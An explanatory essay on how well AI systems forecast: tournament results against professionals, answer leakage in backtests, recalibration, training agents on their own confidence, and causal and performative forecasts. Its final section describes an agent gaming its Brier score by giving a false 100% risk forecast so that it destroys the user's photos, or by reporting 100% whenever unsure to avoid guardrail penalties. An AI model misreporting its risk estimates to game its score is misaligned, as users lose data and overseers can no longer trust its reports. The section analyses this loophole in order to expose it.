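Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part in a tournament with 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their past accuracy, answered 99 of those questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

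Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, which keeps luck on the shared questions from influencing the selection. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability).

A negative score means the professionals did better than the bots. The last column converts the average score into the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the probability the professionals gave it.

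| Season | Average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

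The summer result, which has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval in the last row is a rough calculation from that p-value. It is consistent with either team being about 6% ahead, so the result does not establish that they are equal. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

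An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

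The Cup is a less controlled comparison. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions cover only about four months. Entrants also earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so a system that can check the news constantly has an advantage over a person who can't.

### Why the comparisons disagree

In spring 2026, the bot team was almost level with the professional team, but nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot. By summer, professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten. The individual rankings were less evenly mixed than the close team result would suggest.

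A likely explanation is that averaging helps bots more than professionals. If each member's forecast has a typical error of s and any two members' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each forecast contains much of what the group knows, and their errors are probably similar. Suppose their typical error is 8 percentage points and the correlation between their errors is 0.9. A team of ten would then have a typical error of 7.6 points. The bots worked separately. If each had a larger typical error of 10 points but the correlation was only 0.5, a team of ten would have a typical error of 7.4 points. In this example, the bots are less accurate than the professionals individually but about as accurate as a team.

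These numbers are only an illustration, and the bots' errors may be more similar than in this example, since nine of the ten highest-ranked independent bot makers who answered a survey used the same model, GPT-5.4. Adding more bots doesn't help if the extra ones forecast poorly. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

Rankings also depend on who takes part and how many questions they answer. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants forecast more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, in the lower half.

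Unlike both Metaculus contests, ForecastBench gives half the weight to dataset questions, includes market prices in its market questions, and compares AI systems with people who answered different questions two years earlier. It also uses a form of the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more. A system that is usually right but occasionally far too certain could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still score below professionals on Metaculus.

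Taken together, the results suggest that language models and human forecasters are roughly equally accurate on questions that resolve within months.

### How tests on past events leak answers

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test forecasting systems on questions whose answers are already known. This method, called backtesting, only works if the system cannot find out the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways systems can get the answers.

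A model tested on a past event may have read about it during training. Developers try to prevent this by using only events after the model's cutoff date, when its training data ends, but later changes to the model can add newer information. The model may also find the outcome through search. A website may update an old article without changing its date, so a search limited to pages from before the event can still reveal what happened. The order of the search results can also hint at the outcome, since a search engine may rank an obscure article highly because later events made it important.

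Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose a test made in 2026 contains only settled questions, including whether a certain company will go bankrupt before 2030. The answer must be yes, because the question would still be open if the company had not gone bankrupt.

A few leaked answers in search results can make an AI system falsely appear to match expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. If the system's true score were also 0.111, finding the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions would be enough to lower it to 0.108. Its developers detected leaks in 1.65% of search results, and the share of affected questions could be higher because the system reads many results per question. The system also did well on 64 live market questions, but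 its developers acknowledge that this was too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

Another backtest covered 177 Metaculus questions. After the researchers recalibrated the system's probabilities, it scored 0.0934 (lower is better), compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd, whose probabilities they left unchanged. Without recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. In an informal check by another researcher, the result did not replicate on other questions.

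Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), cited in the review, found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend they did not know an outcome. People have the same difficulty judging what the odds of a football match should have been once they have seen the final score.

In newer, replayable tests, developers collect web pages and data before an event happens, store them with the question and later let the system search only this archive. They can then rerun the question whenever they change a prompt or a model. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting start-ups use such snapshots to improve their systems.

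An archive stops a model from finding the outcome through search, but the model may still have learned it in training. The test is therefore safe only for models whose training data ends before the event, and each new generation of models needs newer questions. A system can also find only what someone saved. If its developers rerun the same questions many times, they may tune it to the peculiarities of those questions. A live test is therefore still necessary at the end. Metaculus had a related problem when it optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to match the forecasts of its human community. The new prompt matched them better than the old one did, but in a live tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old one.

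### From public questions to a user's disk

The forecasts in these tests concern widely followed events that have news coverage, past precedents and exact written criteria for what counts as a yes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on such questions, but describes how far their skill declines on other kinds, including those that depend on a choice, as an open problem.

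An agent deciding whether to delete "old-runs" can find only some of what it needs to know in public sources. A forecasting system can research whether the backup service will survive the year, but the agent has to check the backup logs, file dates and the copy itself to learn whether the backup is complete. The habits of a good forecaster still help, such as searching again after a first result and asking what usually happens in similar cases. But few people have recorded how often backups of old research data turn out to be incomplete, so even a skilled agent may have no base rate.

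Suppose the agent correctly estimates a 6% chance that the service will close, but estimates a 1% chance that the backup is incomplete when the real chance is 20%. It would calculate a 7% chance that the backup will be missing or incomplete when the user needs it. The real figure is 25% if the two problems are independent. A better forecast of the company's future would not correct this error.

Cost is another obstacle. The 15 highest-placed prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, charges a few dollars for an answer that takes ten minutes. Asking the user costs $2 in the full-disk example. An agent that bought a $1.40 forecast before each step of a 50-step task would spend $70, so it could afford forecasts only for a few important decisions.

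Tournament forecasts are also not designed for very small probabilities. In the same survey, 38% of the prize winners set a minimum and maximum for their bots' probabilities, as did 47% of the top 15. The limits make sense in a tournament, where one confident mistake can cancel a season's gains. But an agent that relied on a bot whose forecasts never go below 1% would have to ask before every deletion, because it could never establish that a risk was under the 0.02% threshold for deleting without asking.

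## Correcting and training the probabilities

If an agent overstates its chances of success in much the same way every time, a developer can correct its forecasts without changing the agent. This improves calibration but adds no information about individual cases. Better discrimination between successes and failures requires less random error, more evidence or further training.

### Recalibration after the fact

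The standard correction, Platt scaling, works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability q are

logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)),

which is 0 for 50%, about 1.21 for 77% and about −1.27 for 22%. The developer collects past forecasts with their outcomes and looks for the two numbers a and b that make the corrected forecasts

q′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × logit(q) + b)))

fit those outcomes best. Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down. A slope a above 1 spreads them towards 0% and 100%, and a slope between 0 and 1 pulls them closer together.

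Take an agent that gives itself a 77% chance of success on every task but succeeds in only 22% of them. These figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's averages when it reviewed finished coding work. With a = 1 and b = −2.47, the corrected forecast is 22%. The Brier score was

0.22 × (1 − 0.77)² + 0.78 × 0.77² ≈ 0.474

before the correction and is 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172 afterwards. All of this gain is in calibration. The agent still gives every task the same number, so its AUROC stays at 0.5 and it can't tell good attempts from bad ones.

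The correction can still save money. If success earns $1 and failure costs $3, the agent breaks even at a 75% chance of success. With its original forecast of 77%, this agent accepts every task and loses an average of $2.12 per task. With the corrected forecast of 22%, it declines every task, which avoids the losses but also gives up the tasks it would have completed.

Platt scaling keeps forecasts for different tasks in the same order as long as the slope is positive. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, which no choice of b can change, so developers have to limit forecasts to a range that excludes both values before scaling.

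Metaculus fitted Platt scaling to bot forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. These gains are far smaller than the 0.30 in the example because the bots' original forecasts were much better calibrated.

A correction that improves one system's forecasts can make another's worse. Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, so some developers push them further away by multiplying their log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried this on forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. This may be because the correction also magnifies random errors in the forecasts.

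Fitting the curve to past outcomes avoids guessing its slope, but a log of past deletions may contain no rare harms. If it contains none, the best fit pushes every forecast towards zero.

### Combining several forecasts

A forecaster that answers the same question several times will usually give several different numbers. Averaging them removes some of the random error. For any question and either outcome,

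squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three runs give 10%, 20% and 60%, so their average is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the runs have an average squared error of 0.137, while the squared error of the 30% forecast is 0.090. If the event does happen, the figures are 0.537 and 0.490. Averaging the forecasts therefore reduces the squared error by 0.047 in both cases.

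Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, which lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. By the formula above, a reduction of 0.010 means that individual runs typically differed from their average by about ten percentage points.

Averaging improves discrimination because it reduces the random error that puts forecasts in the wrong order. Its effect on calibration depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each arrive at 80%. Each piece of evidence raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so together they justify odds of 16:1, or 94%. The average is still 80%, which is too cautious. If both forecasters had relied on the same news article, 80% would be right. A developer can fit Platt scaling to past averages and outcomes to estimate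 how much to spread the averages.

Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the forecasts share, because the variance between them is zero. Suppose ten runs read the same outdated status page and each puts the chance that the user's backup is incomplete at 1%. The average is also 1%, even if the real chance is 20%. Using different models doesn't guarantee different errors. A majority vote among the three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested would mostly have repeated their shared mistakes and made them look better supported.

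### Checking forecasts against one another

Some errors are visible before anyone knows the outcome. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must those of any set of outcomes if exactly one of them will occur. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second. Suppose an agent gives a 0.1% chance that a deletion will cause harm and, when asked separately, a 98% chance that it won't. The two answers add up to 1.9 percentage points less than 100%. That gap is 95 times the 0.02% threshold for deleting "old-runs" without asking, so the agent has good reason to ask.

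Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes the two forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes a correct first forecast wrong, although the pair's total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025.

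Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to use the reasoning behind each forecast. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then used the whole group of forecasts and their reasoning to produce new probabilities. Its training gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts.

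The table shows changes from the original forecasts on questions published between May and July 2026. Negative numbers are improvements. "Errors in sums" covers probabilities that should add up to 100%, and "errors in order" covers events where one implies another.

| Method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest consistent change | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
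| GPT-5.1 told to make the group consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

GPT-5.1 removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. The agent that always predicts a 77% chance of success would also pass the consistency check if it always predicted a 23% chance of failure.

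The trained model can change the order of the forecasts, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. However, its gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from the reasoning rather than from consistency. Most of the gain disappeared without the reasoning as input, while removing the consistency penalty or the related questions did not significantly change the Brier score. The trained model's advantage over a plain average of ten runs was also not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

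The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Correcting the forecasts reduced the mean squared error in that sum from 0.047 to 0.005, so the typical error fell from about 22 percentage points to 7. That is still far too large when the threshold for an acceptable risk is 0.02%. Consistency checks are therefore better at exposing an unreliable forecast than at confirming that a risk is very small. Their main advantage is speed, because an agent can run them before it acts instead of waiting years for an outcome.

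### Training an agent on how its attempts end

A developer can also train the agent itself to state better probabilities. Hathidara did this with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote down its confidence of eventual success after choosing each action. In the main experiment the agent worked on household tasks in ALFWorld and made six attempts at each training task. Every attempt ended in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and each confidence c along the way earned a reward of

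1 − (c − Y)².

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. The reward also depended on whether the agent succeeded. The training algorithm compared the six attempts at each task and strengthened the behaviour that had earned more than the average for that task. Hathidara tried four variants of the reward, which differed in how they weighted successes and kept the confidences spread out.

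| Measure | Before training | After training, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19–20% |
| Average confidence, all steps | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
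| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Much of the drop in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of steps came from successful attempts. A constant forecast at that rate would have had a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. In the first three steps, a constant forecast would have scored between 0.15 and 0.16. The trained agents did slightly better, so they had learned something beyond the base rate.

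Training mainly taught the agents to recognise hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks with random variation switched off, the untrained agent gave exactly 50% at its first step every time. In the main test, where its answers could vary, its AUROC at the first step was 0.56, and training raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent had received no feedback from the environment at that point, so it was judging the task.

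Hathidara chose in advance to use the comparison between attempts at the same task as the main measure, but none of the four variants detectably improved it. The comparison is weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. The training signal may also partly explain the result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence in every attempt, which teaches it about the task but not about differences between attempts.

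In a second environment, the text adventures of TextWorld, the trained agent did compare attempts better than the untrained one during the first three steps. But its AUROC was only 0.51, and the gain disappeared over whole attempts. Hathidara could not rule out that part of the early gain came from the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

The training would help a user who wants to let only the most promising attempts continue. Among the 10% of early steps in ALFWorld with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The training would not help a user choose the more promising half of the tasks, since the success rate on those tasks was 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

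Hathidara also compared six reward formulas on recorded shopping sessions. All of them produced an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, including the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is not a proper score. Because AUROC doesn't measure calibration, this result doesn't show that an improper reward keeps probabilities calibrated.

### Training a forecaster on the news

Forecasts of outside events are easier to train because newspapers report thousands of outcomes every day. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions without answer choices, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Of about 745,000 candidate questions, 52,183 passed the checks. More than 40% of the questions picked as the best from each article contained their own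 answer, and a model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting.

The model, OpenForecaster-8B, started from Qwen3-8B. For each question it gave its best guess and the probability q that the guess was right. A correct guess scored 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

2pq − q²,

which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.0025 on average, which gives the model hardly any reason to look for one. When Chandak and colleagues trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases.

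They then added one point for each correct guess. This raises the expected reward for the 5% guess to p + p² = 0.0525, 21 times its previous value. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so reporting an honest probability is still the best choice. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy improved. Rewarding correct guesses alone damaged calibration so badly that the average score fell below zero, worse than reporting 0% confidence every time.

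In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open questions raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on the same number of yes-or-no questions raised the score only to 0.004. Chandak and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no questions give a noisy signal because bad reasoning leads to the right answer half the time. But the model needed some yes-or-no questions in training to improve on the ones that forecasting sites use, so the final training included 2,000 from Metaculus.

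The final test had 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that had not supplied training questions. OpenForecaster-8B scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size, though some larger models answered correctly more often. Its calibration also improved on general knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting.

Another version of the model first learned to imitate the reasoning of xAI's Grok 3 Mini. It ended up with higher accuracy and much better calibration but a slightly lower score. The average score can be written as

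accuracy² − miscalibration + discrimination,

so this version must have been worse at separating its good guesses from its bad ones.

Training on outcomes made the forecasts more consistent in some respects but not all. According to the paper's detailed results, two measures of inconsistency fell by 15% and 4% on questions reaching as far as 2028, although the main text gives 44% and 19%. Forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent, by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other.

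An agent that manages files has no comparable supply of outcomes, because nobody publishes a daily record of which deletions destroyed something valuable.

### Calibration within groups

A forecaster can be calibrated on average and badly wrong about the cases that matter most. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions and gives each a 0.01% risk of harm. Ten turn out to be harmful, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the harm isn't spread evenly:

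| Actions | Number | Harmful | Forecast risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 90,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Irreversible | 10,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| All | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With a threshold of 0.02%, the agent never asks. If each irreversible harm costs $10,000, the nine harms cost $90,000, while asking about all 10,000 irreversible actions at $2 each would have cost $20,000. An analyst who calculated the ECE over all actions would find no calibration error.

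Ordinary Platt scaling can't fix this because it gives equal forecasts the same correction. Fitting a separate correction for each group gives forecasts of 0.001% and 0.09%. This improves both calibration and discrimination (the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.90) because the correction uses a fact about the action that the original forecast ignored.

In Hathidara's results, two of the four reward variants had the lowest ECE over all steps, about 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the other two. In the first three steps the order was reversed, with 0.12 and 0.13 for the first pair and about 0.05 for the second. In those steps, the first pair gave an average confidence of 10% to 11%, although 19% to 20% of the attempts succeeded. A developer who chose a variant by overall ECE would get an agent that is too pessimistic at the start, when stopping a bad attempt saves the most work.

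Correcting each group separately requires enough outcomes in each one, and the number of groups grows quickly as features are added. If each of the six features that Shang and colleagues vary has only two values, there are 64 groups. Ten harmful actions can fall into at most ten of them, leaving at least 54 with no recorded harm. The developer can't tell from the record which of those groups are safe and which have avoided harm only by chance.

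## Forecasts of events that depend on the agent's own choice

Another weakness of estimating probabilities from a log of past deletions is that people chose which directories to delete, and they mostly chose safe ones. The harm rate in the log therefore reflects their choices as well as the danger of deleting, and an agent that chooses differently will cause harm at a different rate. Forecasts about the backup service don't have this problem, because the agent's actions don't affect whether the service closes.

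### Two probabilities of harm

The harm rate among directories that people deleted is a conditional forecast, written P(harm | deleted). It is the probability of harm given that someone deleted the directory. An agent about to act needs a causal forecast, written P(harm | do(delete)), which is the probability of harm if it deletes the directory, regardless of what would otherwise have led to the deletion. The do() marks an action someone takes rather than an event someone observes.

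Suppose a company has 1,000 old directories. Of these, 800 are plainly stale, and deleting one causes harm 0.5% of the time. The other 200 are ambiguous, and deleting one causes harm 20% of the time. Employees deleted 95% of the stale directories and 10% of the ambiguous ones. The table gives the expected number of harms.

| Kind | Directories | Employees deleted | Harms in the log | Harms if the agent deletes all |
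|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 800 | 760 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 7.8 | 44 |

P(harm | deleted) = 7.8 / 780 = 1.0%

P(harm | do(delete)) = 44 / 1,000 = 4.4%

If each harm costs $100 and each question costs $2, the threshold for asking is again 2%. An agent that relies on the 1.0% figure deletes everything without asking and causes $4,400 of damage. Asking about every directory would have cost $2,000. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart asks only about the ambiguous directories, which costs $400, and causes $400 of damage by deleting the stale ones, for a total of $800.

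The log can still yield the 4.4% if it records which kind each directory was. The agent takes the harm rate for each kind k and weights it by that kind's share of all directories, instead of its share of the deleted ones:

P(harm | do(delete)) = Σ_k P(k) × P(harm | deleted, k).

This works only if the recorded kinds of deletion capture everything that influenced both the employees' choices and the harm. If employees spared some directories because they remembered using them, and the log doesn't record this, the estimate will still be too low. The log must also contain enough deletions of each kind. With 4 harms in 20 ambiguous deletions, the true rate for that kind could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, so the overall rate could be between about 1.5% and 9%.

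The bias can also make an action look more dangerous than it is. If people run a repair tool mainly on failing disks, the log will show many lost files after its use, even if the tool saves more files than it destroys.

Forecasts about politics have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer could be yes only because a bad economy helped them win. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, by adding variables such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

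The added variables should describe the situation before the choice. If an agent compares deleting directories with keeping them, but only looks at directories whose files still exist afterwards, deletion will look harmless because the agent has excluded the cases where deletion destroyed something.

Some commercial software already treats forecasts that depend on the user's own choice separately from other conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises users to switch to a different function when they control the condition, such as which vendor to pick.

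### What tests of conditional forecasts have found

There is much less evidence on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to an Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. The institute does not appear to have published the test, so the size of the gap and the number of questions are unknown.

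The experts expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get better. They thought current systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compare with an average smart person. The institute planned to have a better measurement within a few months, but does not appear to have released one yet.

Real events are a poor test of causal forecasts. If the agent deletes a directory, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In a computer game, a researcher can load a saved position, change one thing and play on from both versions. The institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which several civilizations build cities, trade and fight.

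In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. They then changed a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and asked again. For both changes, each of the nine models made forecasts that were closer on average to the outcome of the altered game when it was told about the change.

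In a control test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with an empty one, so the word "if" alone made little difference. With the real change of government as the condition, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The model evidently reacted to the change, but this drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the average gains. Lee and colleagues describe their causal tests as demonstrations. They have not yet released the matching conditional questions, which would use changes that arise naturally across many games, so it is still unclear how much worse models are at causal forecasts than at conditional ones.

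*CivWorldBench* also uses Freeciv and tests eleven models on a wider range of changes. Its developers continue each saved game with a real change, without one, and with a placebo change that should have little or no effect. They measure how well a model predicts the size of the effects with

capture = 1 − Σ |predicted effect − real effect| / Σ |real effect|.

Perfect forecasts have a capture score of 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. If a gift of gold leads to two extra cities and the model predicts five, it scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. On the standard set of games, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. Because of chance differences between the two versions of a game, even an ideal forecaster could only reach about 0.39. Those differences don't explain negative scores, since predicting no effect always earns 0. When the developers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools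 and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score rose to 0.13, so much of its error came from not knowing how the game works.

The models also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. An empty condition had little effect on Opus 4.5's forecasts in the other test, so models may keep their forecasts steady when nothing has changed but adjust them too much after any specific change. An agent with this weakness could report different risks for two equally safe ways of deleting a directory.

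Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not always good at causal ones. The open model GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities such as a civilization's population, but it scored only 0.16 on predicting the direction of effects, compared with 0.33 for Opus 5 (guessing scores 0). In another experiment, four models advised an agent playing the game. Compared with letting the agent review its own plan, advice from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the game score by 1.28 and 1.40 points. Advice from Kimi K3, which was better than either at ordinary forecasts, lowered it by 0.66. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but one of the games shows how a conditional forecast can mislead. The agent had been given the probability of losing a city if a particular condition held, and it treated the loss as certain. Opus 5 corrected this mistake and advised the agent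 to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

### Blocked actions leave no outcome

Suppose the company installs a guardrail that blocks every deletion of an ambiguous directory. From then on, the log contains only deletions of stale directories, 0.5% of which cause harm. If a developer retrains the forecaster on this log without recording the kind of directory, its forecasts for ambiguous directories will fall towards 0.5%. The guardrail may then allow deletions that cause harm 20% of the time.

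Unnecessary blocks are harder to discover than harmful deletions that the guardrail allows. If the guardrail wrongly treats 100 folders of temporary files as dangerous, nobody deletes them, so no outcome contradicts the forecast. But if it allows a harmful deletion, the user will probably notice eventually. The log is therefore more useful for correcting risk forecasts that are too low than those that are too high.

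One remedy is to let a random share of the blocked actions run. If the guardrail allows 5% of the 200 ambiguous deletions, about ten run and cause two harms on average. Each observed harm counts as 1/0.05 = 20 harms in the whole group, so the estimate averages 40, the correct number. A single trial is unreliable, though, because it could easily produce no harms or four, giving an estimate of 0 or 80. The two expected harms cost $200 if each destroys a cache that can be rebuilt for $100, but $20,000 if each destroys data worth $10,000.

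When the possible harm is serious, collecting evidence without destroying anything is safer. The agent can show the user a sample of blocked directories and record which ones the user wants to keep. It can also move a directory to another disk and see whether anyone misses it. Both methods can overlook files that matter, because users forget what they have and need some files only once every few years.

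### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, mentions medical forecasts that help doctors prevent an illness. If the doctors succeed, the forecast looks like a false alarm.

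Retraining on such outcomes can lead a forecaster astray. Suppose deleting an ambiguous directory without a copy causes harm 20% of the time, and a copy always prevents the harm. The higher the forecast q, the more users make a copy first. If their share is 2.5q, a forecast of 20% leads half of them to do so, and the harm rate is

h(q) = 0.20 × (1 − 2.5q).

When the forecast is 20%, harm occurs 10% of the time. If a developer retrains the forecaster on this result, the forecast drops to 10%. Fewer users then make copies, so the harm rate rises to 15%. Two more rounds of retraining give harm rates of 12.5% and 13.75%, and the forecast eventually settles at about 13.3%, where it matches the harm rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, and their main results are conditions under which retraining reaches such a point.

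Retraining doesn't always produce a stable forecast. If users react twice as strongly, all of them make a copy after a forecast of 20%, and no harm occurs. The retrained forecaster then predicts 0%, nobody makes a copy, and the harm rate returns to 20%. The forecast alternates between 20% and 0% for as long as retraining continues.

A stable forecast can also mislead the user. The 13.3% is an average over the third of users who made a copy and the two thirds who did not. Someone who deletes a directory without a copy still faces a 20% risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a baseline forecast that avoids this problem:

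E[Y | X, do(D = 0)].

Here Y is the outcome, X is what the forecaster knows about the case, and D = 0 means that nobody uses the forecasting system. In the example, the baseline forecast is a 20% chance of harm if users ignore the warning. Half of them heed it, so the recorded harm rate is only 10% and the forecast will seem badly calibrated.

Some forecasts make themselves come true. An agent that expects to fail and gives up early will fail, and its forecast will be recorded as correct. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) examine a worst case in which predictions are self-fulfilling among the people in the training data but self-defeating in the wider population, so the forecaster looks better in training than it is in use. They also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. If an agent's warnings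 lead every user to copy their directories, the warnings prevent the most harm, but nobody learns from the outcomes which directories needed copying.

### When a forecast decides which action is taken

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts when the forecaster can't influence which outcome counts towards its score. This condition fails if an agent's forecasts determine what it does. Suppose an agent can free disk space by deleting "old-runs" or a folder of recent photos. It believes that deleting "old-runs" has a 20% chance of causing harm and deleting the photos a 98% chance. It must choose the deletion with the lower forecast, and only that forecast is scored.

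| Report | Forecast for "old-runs" | Forecast for photos | Agent deletes | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 98% | "old-runs" | 0.16 |
| False | 100% | 98% | photos | 0.02 |

The agent gets a much better score by destroying the photos, because that outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for "old-runs" doesn't lower its score, since nobody learns what would have happened. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes the same loophole in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each option and the forecasts guide the choice. The market cancels all trades on options that nobody carries out, so traders lose no money on false forecasts about them.

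A guardrail can create a similar incentive. If it blocks every action the agent forecasts to be high-risk, and only completed actions are scored, the agent can avoid penalties by forecasting 100% whenever it is unsure.

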